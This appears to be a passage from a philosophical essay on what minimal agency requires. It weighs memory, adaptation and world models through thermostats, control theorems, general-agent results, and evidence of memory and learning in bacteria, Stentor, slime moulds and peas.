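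Finding the pattern isn't enough for agency either. A camera with a program that counts votes could work out the code without opening a door, just as the logger only files its averages.

A better argument for requiring memory is that the result of an act comes after the act. When the forager finds nothing behind the door, the light may already be off. If its output depends only on its present input, it cannot connect the failure with the colour it saw and the choice it made. To correct itself, it has to carry something forward. The adaptation account therefore excludes the fixed-rule forager but accepts the one with a single bit. (Butlin's version of the learning account excludes even the forager that pools its results, since opening a door affects that day's meal but not the next day's light.)

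But the memory can be outside the device. Suppose a forager with no internal memory reads a chalk mark on the wall, which indicates one of the two codes, and changes the mark if it finds no food. Each of its outputs depends only on what it senses at that moment, either the light and the mark or the empty space and the mark. Yet it finds food exactly as often as the forager with one bit. Anyone who requires internal memory has to deny that this device is an agent while accepting that the one-bit forager is, although the two differ only in whether the bit is stored inside or outside the device. Similarly, a game-playing program can play well from the present position because the board holds what matters about earlier moves.

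Chance can sometimes replace memory too. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) describes an environment with three states, two of which look the same. Reaching the third requires a different action in each. A reactive system with no randomness always does the same thing in both, so it never gets there. A system that remembers its last action can try one and then the other. A system that picks its actions at random also gets there eventually, without remembering anything. This works because the system can keep trying. The forager opens only one door a day, so guessing is right only 50% of the time.

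One could still require memory of the stronger kind, which extracts what separate events have in common. The one-bit forager lacks this. It abandons a correct rule whenever the light misleads it, because a single failure looks the same whether the light was wrong or the code has changed. Telling the two apart takes information from several days, if only as a count.

This is a real difference in ability, but it seems a poor place to draw the line for agency. In a stable habitat where the light is always reliable, both foragers open the same doors from the second day on, and both do so because of how their earlier choices turned out. Someone who thinks agency is a capacity could still draw the line here, because only one of them could cope with an unreliable light. They would have to explain why this capacity decides the matter, and the only reason the example gives is that the device would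 eat more often.

### Three classes of system

Kagan and colleagues argue for a requirement stronger than memory. They look at how a system transforms the information it receives, and they object to inferring agency from behaviour because behaviour can mislead in both directions. The best poker player at a table may lose through bad luck, and a system may behave like an agent although its internal processes are quite different from an agent's.

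Let I be the input, R the output and ε random noise. A Class I system is reactive and has no memory:

R(t) = α(t) · I(t) + ε(t)

The gain α may drift over time, but the input does not change it, so the output is a scaled copy of the input with some noise. Class I includes resistors and simple reflexes.

A Class II system has internal state but follows fixed rules:

R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t)

Here T is a transformation that may filter the input, apply a threshold to it or reshape it in some other way, but T itself never changes. In a Class III system, it does:

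R(t) = T_t[I(t)] + ε(t), and then T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R(t))

The rule G updates the transformation after each output, and Kagan and colleagues restrict agency to systems of this kind.

The simulations cover one system from each class. The Class I system is a "thermostatic switch", whose gain alternates between two fixed values. The Class II system is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages previously applied to it. An internal variable η tracks those voltages and fades when the voltage is off. The Class III system is a memristor with an extra mechanism that slowly adjusts the strength and offset of its input based on running averages of its recent activity.

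| Simulated system | Response when the input suddenly reverses | Output plotted against a steadily repeating input |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostatic switch | Immediate and proportional | Two straight lines |
| Memristor | Gradual, with traces of the previous cycle | A loop that repeats |
| Adaptive memristor | Gradual, and different from cycle to cycle | A loop that drifts |

The loops indicate memory, because the same input gives different outputs depending on what came before. The drift indicates that the response itself is changing. Kagan and colleagues also fed the systems a wave whose frequency rose from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second. The ordinary memristor's sensitivity settled at a constant level, while the adaptive memristor's rose markedly after 30 to 40 seconds.

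### Testing the classes

The simulated thermostat lacks most of what makes something a thermostat. It is an amplifier, and a regular internal signal switches its gain up and down whatever the input is. It has no setpoint, and the simulation contains no room, so the output never changes a later input. Its lack of memory follows from the equation that defines it, and is not evidence about a device that turns on a heater because a room is cold.

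The equations also help explain why their lists put on-off thermostats in both Class I and Class II. T can apply a threshold, which points to Class II. But T[I(t)] can depend on the present input alone, so a system can satisfy the Class II equation without memory.

Class II systems therefore both lose information about the input and keep information about the past. The memoryless thermostat does only the first. The controller with an error accumulator keeps information about the past, but anyone who knows its rule and starting total can work out every past error from its sequence of outputs. It would therefore belong with the reactive systems if the test is whether the input can be recovered.

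The line between Class II and Class III is no firmer. In the adaptive memristor, the offset *b* changes like this:

db/dt = γ(η* − η̄)

Here η̄ is a slow average of the internal variable, η* is a target for that average, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. The equation has the same form as the one for the running total in the heating controller, which grows at the rate 20 − T. If the offset counts as a changing rule, the running total should too, and a fairly ordinary thermostat would be in Class III. Kagan and colleagues assign η to the memory, not the rule, because the law that governs it is fixed. But the law that governs *b* is also fixed, so the classification depends on which variables we choose to call part of the rule.

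Recurrent neural networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves at each step, raise a similar problem. Kagan and colleagues put them in Class III, but after training they usually keep the same weights and change only their activity. They therefore seem to have a changing state but a fixed rule for updating it.

Class III systems also don't need to learn. Kagan and colleagues state that the adaptive memristor adjusts its sensitivity without learning, much as an eye adjusts to a dark room. A forager with this ability might respond better to dim lights, but it would still have the wrong code in half of all habitats.

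Their equation even leaves out the result of an action, which the one-bit forager needs. G receives only the old transformation and the output, so after the output "left", finding food and finding nothing would lead to the same next rule. Their verbal description does mention the outcome of earlier behaviour, and adding the result as another input to G could repair the equation. The repaired version would be close to a requirement for learning, and would need an argument for why agents must learn. Their simulations show that memory and adaptation have measurable effects, but not that either is necessary for agency.

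### Does good control require a model?

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) tried to prove something like the claim that nothing can control its surroundings well without a model of them. If that were true, anyone who held that agents are good controllers would need no separate argument that agents must have models.

The heated room from earlier illustrates their argument. If it is O degrees outside and the heater runs at a constant rate *u*, the room settles at O + 10u. Suppose the heater has two settings:

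| Outside temperature | Room with heating at 1 | Room with heating at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 20 °C | 30 °C |
| 0 °C | 10 °C | 20 °C |

Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is lower when the outcomes are less scattered. A controller that uses setting 1 on mild days and setting 2 on cold days always produces 20 °C, so the entropy is zero.

If an optimal controller sometimes used both settings in the same weather, and they led to different outcomes, one could shift some probability from one setting to the other so that one outcome became more common and the other rarer. This would lower the entropy, so the controller couldn't have been optimal. All the settings that an optimal controller uses in a given kind of weather must therefore lead to the same outcome. Picking one of them for each kind of weather gives a mapping from states of the system to actions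 of the controller, which is what Conant and Ashby mean by a model.

Their theorem is that the simplest optimal controller acts according to such a mapping. They admit that other controllers may be equally successful without being models in this sense. If the room had two identical heaters, for instance, a controller could toss a coin each day to choose between them. Its choice would not correspond to anything in the weather, but the room would be just as warm. Conant and Ashby describe such controllers as unnecessarily complex. Their title claims more, since it refers to every good regulator.

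Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the mapping can also be trivial, since it might assign the same action to every state. A heater that always ran at one rate would then count as a model of the weather if no other policy did better. Low entropy also isn't quite the same as success. If the heater had a third setting, a controller could hold the room at exactly 30 °C in all weathers and score as well as one that held it at 20 °C.

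Most importantly for memory, the mapping goes from the system's present state to the controller's present action. A reactive policy is such a mapping, so even if every good controller had to be a model in this sense, it wouldn't follow that it had to remember, predict or learn anything.

Conant and Ashby were mainly interested in controllers that detect a disturbance before it does harm. They regarded control by error as primitive, because the controller can respond only after an error has occurred. A cow has both kinds of control. A centre in its brain makes it produce more heat if its blood cools. But if ice-cold air blows past the cow, its blood temperature rises without falling first, because its skin has already detected the cold.

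### Perfect control with no error to go on

The internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham developed for linear systems in the 1970s, gives a better reason for requiring a model. Once a controller has removed the error completely, it has to generate the right response itself, as the heating controller did with its running total. *Noise equals control* (2025) explains the word "model" in a similar way, noting that the controller has access to only some of the variables and has to reconstruct the disturbance from them.

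The running total stays the same when the error is zero, which suits a constant disturbance but not one that keeps changing. Suppose the outside temperature swings between 0 °C and 10 °C every 24 hours. With the same settings as before, the room temperature still swings by about one degree on either side of 20 °C. To remove that swing entirely, the controller needs a part that can produce a 24-hour cycle of its own.

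In *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, Wonham (2018) states the principle in two parts. Perfect regulation by error feedback requires an internal model. Perfect regulation that also survives small changes in the system requires both error feedback and an internal model. Wonham compares the controller to the river pilot who taught Mark Twain to steer by the shape of the river in his head rather than the one before his eyes.

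The comparison fits the mathematics. The general proof has strong assumptions, which *The Internal Model Principle* explains in plain language. One is that while the system is in a desired state, the controller's next state depends only on its own previous state. The controller therefore runs by itself, in step with the world, as a correctly set clock keeps pace with the sun. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, show that an observer can interpret such a controller as having beliefs about its environment. These beliefs change as the environment does, but the controller never uses its inputs to revise them in any interesting way.

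The principle implies that some systems need memory, since a controller can't keep generating a signal without internal state. But it applies only to perfect regulation. The proportional controller has no memory and lets the room cool by two degrees when the outside temperature falls by ten. That is good enough for most purposes, and the principle doesn't require such a controller to have a model. The principle doesn't require learning either, because an engineer can build in the running total or the 24-hour cycle. Wonham describes the result as capturing only a primitive "intelligence" and leaves adaptation and learning open.

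### Models that an observer can attribute

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem that also covers imperfect controllers, if they keep things within acceptable limits. An observer first chooses a "good set" of combined states of the system and its environment. The system is a good regulator if the good set contains some group of states that the system and environment never leave once they are in it. The theorem is that an observer can interpret any such system as having beliefs about its environment that change consistently with what it senses, and according to which its goal is always satisfied.

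A thermostat with one bit of memory shows how this works. Suppose the room can be at 19, 20 or 21 °C, and all three are acceptable. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on at 19 and off at 21, and otherwise leaves it as it was. The combination of heater and room then repeats this cycle:

on at 19 → on at 20 → off at 21 → off at 20 → on at 19

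The heater is on only when the room is at 19 or 20, so an observer can say that the thermostat "believes" the room is at one of these temperatures. After one step of heating, it should believe the room is at 20 or 21. If the sensor then registers 21, that belief should narrow to 21. The heater now goes off, but "off" corresponds to the belief that the room is at 20 or 21. This belief is less precise than it could be, but it is consistent because Virgo and colleagues allow a system to forget.

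The theorem needs few assumptions because its conclusion is so weak. Virgo and colleagues apply it to a doorstop, which has only one state. An observer can interpret the doorstop as believing that the door is in a position it should be in, but this belief never changes and plays no role. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change as she finds clues and talks to witnesses. Most systems fall between the two. The theorem covers all of them, so it can't show that a particular controller has the kind of model that the modelling account requires. Virgo and colleagues emphasise that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system.

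The theorem also doesn't apply directly to the forager if the good set consists of days with food. Even the best forager goes hungry on about one day in ten, so it never stays in that set permanently. Virgo and colleagues' proof covers systems without randomness, and they don't think its extension to systems with randomness is obvious.

### Agents with many goals

Richens and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion by assuming a much more competent agent, one that can pursue many different goals on request, including goals with several steps. They prove that anyone who knows how such an agent responds to each goal can work out an approximate world model, meaning the probability that each action, in each state, leads to each possible next state.

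The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose the forager must follow the light for ten mornings and declare at the start whether it is aiming for at most *r* meals or for more than *r*. If the light is correct 90% of the time, the chance of more than eight meals is about 74%, and the chance of more than nine is about 35%. A competent forager therefore aims for "more than eight" when *r* is eight but for "at most nine" when *r* is nine. If the light were correct only half the time, the forager would switch between *r* = 4 and *r* = 5. We can roughly estimate the light's reliability from where the forager switches.

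Let P be the true probability, *n* the greatest number of steps in the goals, and δ the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible agent. The error in the estimate is then at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P = 0.9 and an agent always does as well as possible on goals of up to 19 steps, the error is at most 0.1. Lowering that limit to 0.01 takes goals of about 1,800 steps. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model.

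Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and this error fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

The result doesn't extend to short-sighted agents, which only pursue goals that their next action can achieve. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance by such an agent doesn't narrow down the probabilities. For example, if red means left, the ordinary forager's best choice on red is left whether the light is correct 60% or 90% of the time. An observer can therefore tell from its behaviour which door is better, but not by how much.

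The theorem also doesn't cover systems with a single task, even if that task takes many steps. The proof depends on comparing what an agent does when given different goals, and a thermostat can only regulate temperature. Such a system may still contain a model, but finding it would require another method.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "model" covers many different things, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world. Richens and colleagues show that the agent's policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. They describe the agent as having learned the model, but their proof concerns only what the policy contains, so it would apply equally if an engineer had somehow written down the right response to every goal in advance.

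The proof doesn't establish much of a need for memory either. For the goals it uses, the agent reveals its knowledge in its first action. After that, it can succeed by returning to the same state and repeating the same action, without keeping count. Other goals with many steps would require the agent to remember where it is in a task, as the sphex wasp does, but not to use memory to find a pattern.

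Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can observe the full state of its environment and doesn't act at random. Cifuentes removes both assumptions for agents whose failure rate, relative to the best possible agent, is below one half. The result then holds even in an environment where every state looks the same. Cifuentes explains that the agent can achieve the goals there by moving at random after its first choice, since nothing penalises it for taking a long time. It can also achieve them without being able to tell, because the goals refer to the true state of the environment. If they referred only to what the agent observes, an agent in such an environment could be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying states.

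## What bacteria, slime moulds and plants remember and learn

The foraging device with two doors is imaginary, so we can decide what it remembers. With living cells, researchers have to infer this from behaviour, and a response that looks like learning may have a simpler cause, such as fatigue. There is strong evidence that very simple organisms have memory, but much weaker evidence that they learn which events go together.

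### Four seconds of memory in a bacterium

*Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs of about a second. Between runs it tumbles for about a tenth of a second, which points it in a random new direction. Runs towards a higher concentration of an attractant, such as a sugar, last longer, so on average the bacterium drifts towards the attractant. This behaviour, called chemotaxis, requires some way of detecting whether the concentration is rising.

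A cell could do that without memory by comparing the concentrations at its two ends. *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Macnab and Koshland, 1972) tested this in a related bacterium by suddenly changing the liquid around it from one uniform concentration to another, so that there was no difference between the two ends to detect. The bacteria still tumbled after a decrease and swam unusually smoothly after an increase, so they must have been comparing the present with the past.

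To find out how far back the comparison goes, researchers attached cells to glass by a single flagellum, one of the rotating filaments that drive them, so that the motor turned the cell body instead. Counterclockwise rotation corresponds to a run and clockwise rotation to a tumble. Segall (1985), in *Chemotaxis of Escherichia coli Studied Using Iontophoretic Stimulation*, gave such cells brief pulses of attractant. Their counterclockwise rotation rose above its usual level, then fell below it, and was back to normal within five seconds. Segall, Block and Berg (1986), in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, concluded that the cell gives the past second a positive weight and the three seconds before that a negative weight. If the two weights are equal, the cell responds to

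(average over the last second) − (average over the three seconds before)

In a constant concentration, however high, the difference is zero. If the concentration suddenly rises from 10 to 12 units, the difference is 2 after one second, about 1.3 after two seconds, and zero again after four.

The receptors store the earlier value. When attractant binds to them, they inhibit CheA, an enzyme whose activity leads to tumbling, so the cell keeps swimming. Two other enzymes adjust the receptors more slowly. CheR attaches small chemical tags (methyl groups), which restore CheA's activity, and CheB removes them. Since CheA also activates CheB, a drop in CheA's activity lets the tags build up until the activity is back to normal. The number of tags reflects the concentration the cell has adapted to, and a change in concentration acts on the receptors before the number of tags can adjust.

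*Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology* (2025) describes this as integral feedback, which is also how the heating controller with an error accumulator works. In a simplified form, if *a* is CheA's activity, a₀ its normal level and *m* the number of tags,

dm/dt = k(a₀ − a)

Mutants that can neither add nor remove the tags provide a good control. Segall, Block and Berg found that these mutants weight the concentrations sensed over the past second much as normal cells do, but do not make the short-term comparison with the seconds before. After a small step change in concentration, they failed to adapt for as long as 12 seconds.

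The four-second figure applies to small, brief stimuli. After a very large increase in attractant, adaptation can take five to ten minutes. Mayo and Soto (2025), in *Bacterial chemotaxis considering memory effects*, use a memory time of 19 seconds in their mathematical model, during which a cell can swim about half a millimetre. A longer memory isn't always more useful. Another mutant's weighting covers at least the past 40 seconds. A normal cell would change direction dozens of times in that period, so most of a memory that long would concern directions the cell was no longer swimming in.

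Unlike the data logger, the bacterium uses its memory to act. It also pools many molecular events to estimate a trend, but what it detects while following one gradient to food doesn't change how it follows the next.

A bacterium doesn't usually detect whether moving up a chemical gradient benefited it. Segall notes that bacteria also respond to chemicals that resemble attractants but that they can't use as food. On the adaptation account, this counts against bacteria being agents, at least for those chemicals. Oxygen is a less clear case, because the response to it depends on the cell's own energy-producing machinery.

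Georgia Tech's *Bacteria Can Learn and Form Memories Without a Brain* (2026) reports research in which bacteria stored memories across generations. If a cell acts on something that happened to its ancestor, anyone applying the learning account has to decide whether the two cells are the same learner, as with copied software.

### Getting used to being tapped

*Stentor coeruleus* is a trumpet-shaped single cell, about a millimetre long, that anchors itself in ponds and filters food from the water. It contracts into a ball when jolted, and it can't feed while contracted. *Habituation as optimal filtering* points out that a jolt could come from a predator or from harmless turbulence. After repeated mild jolts, the cell stops contracting. This decline in response to a repeated stimulus is called habituation.

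*A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* (2026) reports a Harvard experiment in which a device tapped dishes of cells from below. Each cell received 60 taps, rested, and then received 60 more. The researchers tried three intervals between taps (one to three minutes) and four rest periods (one to five hours), with 100 cells for each of the twelve combinations. With taps a minute apart and an hour's rest, a typical cell's chance of contracting halved after about 11 taps in the first series and after 36% fewer in the second. The average chance across all the cells fell gradually, but each cell's own chance dropped quite abruptly, in some after three taps and in others after nearly thirty.

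Experiments by Wood in 1969 indicated that habituation depends on how many taps a cell receives, not on how often it contracts. This counts against fatigue, the simplest explanation for the decline, because fatigue should increase with the number of contractions.

A more serious rival explanation for the faster decline in the second series is that the cells may have started it partly habituated, because after an hour's rest their initial response had recovered to only about 70% of its original level. The Harvard group therefore compared how fast the response was falling when it had reached the same level in each series. Leftover habituation alone would make the two speeds equal, but they differed in all twelve combinations. A reviewer who had suspected incomplete recovery agreed that it did not fit the data. The cell seems to have a second, slower memory that affects how quickly the first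 one changes.

The chemistry is still uncertain. UCSF (2026) describes the machinery as similar to that in human neurons, but the resemblance is incomplete. *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026) reports that *Stentor* habituates faster when drugs block its protein production. Such drugs have the opposite effect in animals.

Habituation combines separate events, because no single tap produces it. But a leaky counter is enough for a basic version. Each tap adds to a total, the total drains away over time, and the cell responds less when the total is high. *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales* (2026) draws on research into worms, zebrafish, electronic circuits and nickel oxide. If habituation were enough for agency, a piece of nickel oxide might therefore count as an agent.

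The behaviour of a related species, *Stentor roeselii*, looks more like trying alternatives. Under repeated irritation, it may bend away, reverse the beating of the tiny hairs round its mouth, contract, and finally let go and swim off. Harvard Medical School compares this to how animals avoid unpleasant stimuli. The cell must have some internal state, since the same irritation produces different responses at different times. It also comes closer than the thermostat to William James's standard of varying the means to a fixed end. But a fixed programme that moves to the next step while the irritation lasts could produce the same sequence. To show learning, the cell would have to start a later episode with whatever had worked in an earlier one.

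### A weak tap before a strong one

In associative learning, an organism comes to treat one event as a sign of another. Pavlov's dogs, for example, salivated at a sound that had repeatedly come before food. In the 1950s, Beatrice Gelber reported something similar in the single-celled *Paramecium*. She repeatedly lowered a wire coated with edible bacteria into a dish, and later found that the cells gathered round a clean wire. Critics replied that bacteria from the coated wire might still have been in the water. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021) argues that biologists dismissed her work too readily.

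In another experiment, *Paramecium* came to avoid a vibration that researchers had paired with electric shocks. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* notes that the experiment did not rule out sensitization, in which shocks make a cell react more strongly to everything, even when nothing predicts the shocks.

In a later experiment described in Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*, Gershman's group gave *Stentor* cells a weak tap followed one second later by a strong one, and repeated the pair every 45 seconds. Over roughly the first ten pairs, a growing share of cells contracted at the weak tap. The response then faded, presumably because the cells were getting used to both taps. Naked Science's *Одноклеточный организм проявил способность к сложному обучению* adds that cells given only weak taps hardly contracted,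 and that the effect depended on the interval between the weak and strong taps.

The weak-tap group shows that the strong taps mattered, but it can't rule out sensitization, because those cells never received strong taps. The more decisive comparison is with cells that receive just as many strong taps at times unrelated to the weak ones. The effect of the interval does favour association, since a cell that had only become more reactive overall should respond much the same whichever tap came just before the strong one.

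This result also needs independent replication, because even animals with brains have proved difficult to test. Kelso, Snyder and Gershman (2026), in *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms*, paired light with shocks, using both a historical method and modern ones. They found no evidence of learning, although flatworms had become famous for learning in earlier experiments of this kind.

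### A slime mould that slows down on schedule

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single giant cell that creeps in search of food. In an experiment published in 2008, Saigusa and colleagues exposed it to three spells of cold, dry air at regular intervals. Tachikawa (2009), in *A mathematical model for period-memorizing behavior in Physarum plasmodium*, gives the intervals as 30 to 90 minutes. The slime mould slowed down during each spell. It slowed down again at about the time a fourth spell would have been due, even though conditions had stayed favourable.

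Resonance may be enough to explain how the cell anticipates a cold spell, though this looks like pattern-finding because an interval is a relation between events and no single cold spell contains it. Suppose the cell contains chemical oscillators with periods of 40, 60 and 90 minutes, and cold spells at 0, 60 and 120 minutes give each of them an equal push. The 60-minute oscillator is at the same point in its cycle every time, so the pushes add up to 3. The 40-minute oscillator has gone through one and a half cycles by the second push, which therefore cancels the first, and the third leaves it with a total of 1. In the 90-minute oscillator, the pushes are evenly spread round the cycle and cancel out. The 60-minute oscillator is now the strongest, and it will next reach the same point in its cycle at 180 minutes, when the fourth spell would have come.

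In the same way, a child's swing responds most strongly to pushes that come at the right rhythm. *Memristive model of amoeba's learning* (2008) models the slime mould's behaviour with an electrical circuit. If the slime mould finds a pattern, then a fairly simple circuit can too, so finding patterns in this thin sense isn't enough to make something an agent.

*Memory models of adaptive behaviour* (2013) reports that slime moulds slow down periodically after a single cold spell as well as after three. In an untrained mould, this would suggest a built-in rhythm rather than a learned one, because a single spell gives it no interval to remember, but in a trained mould the spell might be reviving a rhythm that had faded.

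Slime moulds also keep some of their memory outside themselves. They leave a trail of slime that affects where they go next, much as the chalk mark on the wall guided the forager with no internal memory.

In the best-controlled experiment, slime moulds had to cross a bridge coated with quinine, a bitter substance they avoid, to reach food. *Thoughts from the forest floor* describes how they gradually became less reluctant to cross over five days. Exhaustion or a general loss of sensitivity to chemicals should have made them tolerate caffeine too, but they still avoided it. Other slime moulds that had got used to caffeine still avoided quinine.

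The habituated response persisted when one slime mould fused with another. One possible explanation is that the cell absorbs some of the repellent and the stored repellent is the memory, which fusion could then physically pass on.

### Peas in a maze

Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Learning by Association in Plants*, trained garden peas in Y-shaped mazes. Peas grow towards light, and for three days a fan signalled which arm was about to be lit, blowing from that arm for some plants and from the opposite arm for others. The plants then grew into one arm or the other with only the fan running.

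The experiment needed two groups because a plant that only bends away from wind would do so in both. Gagliano and colleagues reported that trained plants tended to grow toward where the fan's position indicated light would appear, even when this was away from where the light had last been. Fans did not affect which way untrained plants grew.

Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the experiment with more plants and did not get the same result. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020) replied in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* that Markel's protocol was unsuitable for testing associative learning. Markel compared the two set-ups in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'* (2020) and argued that their differences could not explain the failure to replicate.

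The burden of proof is on those who say peas can learn, though a failed replication doesn't prove that they can't. *Debunking a myth* cites a review of studies of associative learning in plants, mostly from the 1960s. Some of the results were positive and some negative, and nobody had replicated any of the positive ones.

Dretske excluded plants because evolution, not the individual's own past, explains what they do. If the pea result held up, that objection would not apply to a pea that had learned what the fan meant. There is better evidence for habituation in the sensitive plant *Mimosa*, which folds its leaflets when something touches them but reopens them during steady rain.

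### Conditioning a network of genes

Genes affect one another through the proteins they produce, and a gene network is a mathematical model of these effects. Such a network can learn an association in a simple way. Suppose signal A always turns on a response, and signal B alone does nothing. A third gene, M, turns on only when A and B occur together, and then keeps itself on. If B triggers the response whenever M is on, the network will respond to B alone after a single pairing of A with B.

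This network stores one bit and can't distinguish a reliable connection from a coincidence. It can learn only the association it is wired for. *Evolution of Associative Learning in Chemical Networks* raises this problem for chemical learning more generally, since each association seems to need its own pathway. A network with ten signals would then need 45 versions of M, one for each possible pair. Brains avoid the problem because every connection between neurons can use the same learning rule.

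*Learning in Transcriptional Network Models* looks for such abilities in 35 published models of biological networks. It tries every way of choosing one gene as the response, another as the stimulus that already triggers it, and a third as the stimulus to be trained. A network of ten genes has 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 such combinations. Some of these many attempts will probably succeed by luck, so the paper also tests 500 random networks for comparison.

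These results show what the equations allow, but not whether the corresponding cells learn this way. *Engineering Basal Cognition* (2026) moves closer to an answer by designing minimal genetic circuits for habituation and sensitization. *Training Ecosystems* (2026) instead looks for learning in models of whole ecosystems. If a pond passed such a test, it would be more natural to conclude that learning, in this sense, doesn't make something an agent than to call the pond an agent.

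### Learning from events and learning from actions

Accounts of agency that require learning differ in the kind they require. Butlin's condition and the adaptation account require an organism to change because of the effects of its own actions, whereas most of these experiments test whether it changes because of what happens to it.

| Finding | Does it combine separate episodes? | Do the results of the organism's actions drive the change? |
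|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* following a gradient | No | No |
| *Stentor* ignoring taps | Yes, roughly by counting | No, taps count even if the cell doesn't contract |
| *Stentor* responding to a weak tap | Yes, if sensitization isn't the cause | No, the strong tap comes anyway |
| Slime mould slowing on schedule | Yes, through the interval | No |
| Slime mould crossing quinine | Yes | Possibly, since crossing leads to food |
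| Pea following a fan | Yes, if the result is real | No, the training schedule is fixed |

The *Stentor* result with paired taps would probably satisfy Dretske, as the sea slug's training did. Some internal state indicates the weak tap and comes to cause contraction because of what that tap predicted. The result wouldn't satisfy Butlin, because contracting made no difference to what happened next.

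An experimenter could change that by giving a cell the strong tap only when it contracts at the weak one, and pairing it with a second cell that gets the same taps at the same times, whatever the second cell does. Both would get used to the taps, but if the first cell stopped contracting sooner, it would have learned something from the results of its own behaviour, and the case for calling it an agent would be much stronger on both accounts.

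None of this matters to the self-maintenance account, which counts bacteria as agents whether or not they learn.

### Agency without cognition?

Some biologists go further and call such organisms cognitive. *The cognitive cell* (2015) treats memory as part of the foundation of cognition, and defines it as keeping information acquired during an organism's lifetime long enough to affect behaviour. *E. coli* clearly meets this definition. Opponents can accept all of biologists' findings about the bacterium and still call what it does physiology rather than cognition.

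When an insect wounds a leaf of thale cress, a chemical signal sets off waves of calcium that travel to distant parts of the plant and activate its defences. *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* (2026) notes that nobody seriously disputes this. Researchers disagree about whether to call it information processing in a cognitive sense or sophisticated physiology without a mind.

The heating controller also keeps information from its past and uses it to act, which is a difficulty for the cognitive view. The definition excludes the controller only because it isn't an organism. But then the definition relies largely on being alive, which already gives the bacterium a claim to agency without any mention of cognition. It seems simpler to say that the bacterium acts and uses a few seconds of memory to do so.

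The comparison with animal minds can still be useful if it suggests what to test. Researchers studied faster relearning in *Stentor* partly because animals show it, and the cells showed it too. Calling *E. coli* cognitive would be more informative if it led to a similar discovery, such as finding that a bacterium follows a gradient differently because the last one did not lead it to food.

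## Whether agency belongs to the system or to the description

Two biologists can agree about everything a bacterium's receptors do and still disagree about whether the bacterium is an agent. One of them may have missed something about the bacterium. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can measure a system's agency without first making certain choices, so the two biologists may instead have chosen differently. It calls a set of such choices a reference frame, the term physicists use for the point of view from which they measure motion.

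"Agency Is Frame-Dependent" starts from the conditions for agency in Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), but treats having a goal and adapting in pursuit of it as separate conditions. To apply these conditions, an observer has to choose a boundary, a set of causal variables, a standard for meaningful goals and a standard for meaningful adaptation.

### Four choices about a thermostat

One could draw the boundary of a thermostat around the box on the wall, or include the heater, or include the householder who turns the dial. Niels Bohr similarly observed that a stick may count as part of the person holding it or as part of her surroundings, depending on what she is doing. Abel and colleagues accept that the choice of boundary may seem different in kind from the other choices, because it settles which system one is asking about, so their argument doesn't depend on it alone.

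The choice of causal variables matters because an agent must be the source of its own actions. A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall hit by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. If an observer considers only the room's temperature and the thermostat's switch, the temperature seems to control the switch. Including the setpoint shows that part of the cause is inside the thermostat. Including the householder's wishes puts the source outside it again.

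Goals are harder because too many of them fit a system's behavior. Abel and colleagues imagine a broken thermostat that sets the room to 20 degrees whatever it senses. One can still say that this is its goal.

They also cite a classic result from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer the reward a system is pursuing from its behaviour. If every outcome is worth zero, every policy is optimal. Heating a cold room is then exactly as good as leaving it cold, so a working thermostat, a broken one and one with its wires crossed all behave optimally. The observer therefore needs some further principle, such as a preference for simple rewards, to say which goals are meaningful.

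The remaining choice is what counts as adaptation. A thermostat that turns the heater on at 18 °C and off at 21 °C adapts if any change of output in response to input is enough, but not if its rule has to change. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the useful question is what it adapts to.

### What follows from having to choose

These examples might show only that measuring agency requires a convention. A stronger conclusion is that several conventions are equally good, and an even stronger one is that there is no fact of the matter about whether a thermostat is an agent.

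Measuring temperature requires a convention too, since 18 °C is also 64.4 °F, but a room has a temperature whichever scale is used. Motion is a closer comparison. A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving at 100 km/h relative to the track. Both descriptions are true, neither is better, and a simple rule converts one into the other.

Abel and colleagues make a good case that measuring agency requires a convention. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their examples mostly show the weaker claim that more than one choice is possible. The zero reward function fits the thermostat and every other device, so it doesn't help anyone predict what the thermostat will do. Someone who attributes to the thermostat the goal of keeping the room at 20 °C can predict that the heater will run longer when a window is open. Similarly, an observer who ignores the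 setpoint leaves out a real cause, which anyone could discover by turning the dial.

They also say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and leave the question to further research. But if some principle is defensible, the choice is not arbitrary.

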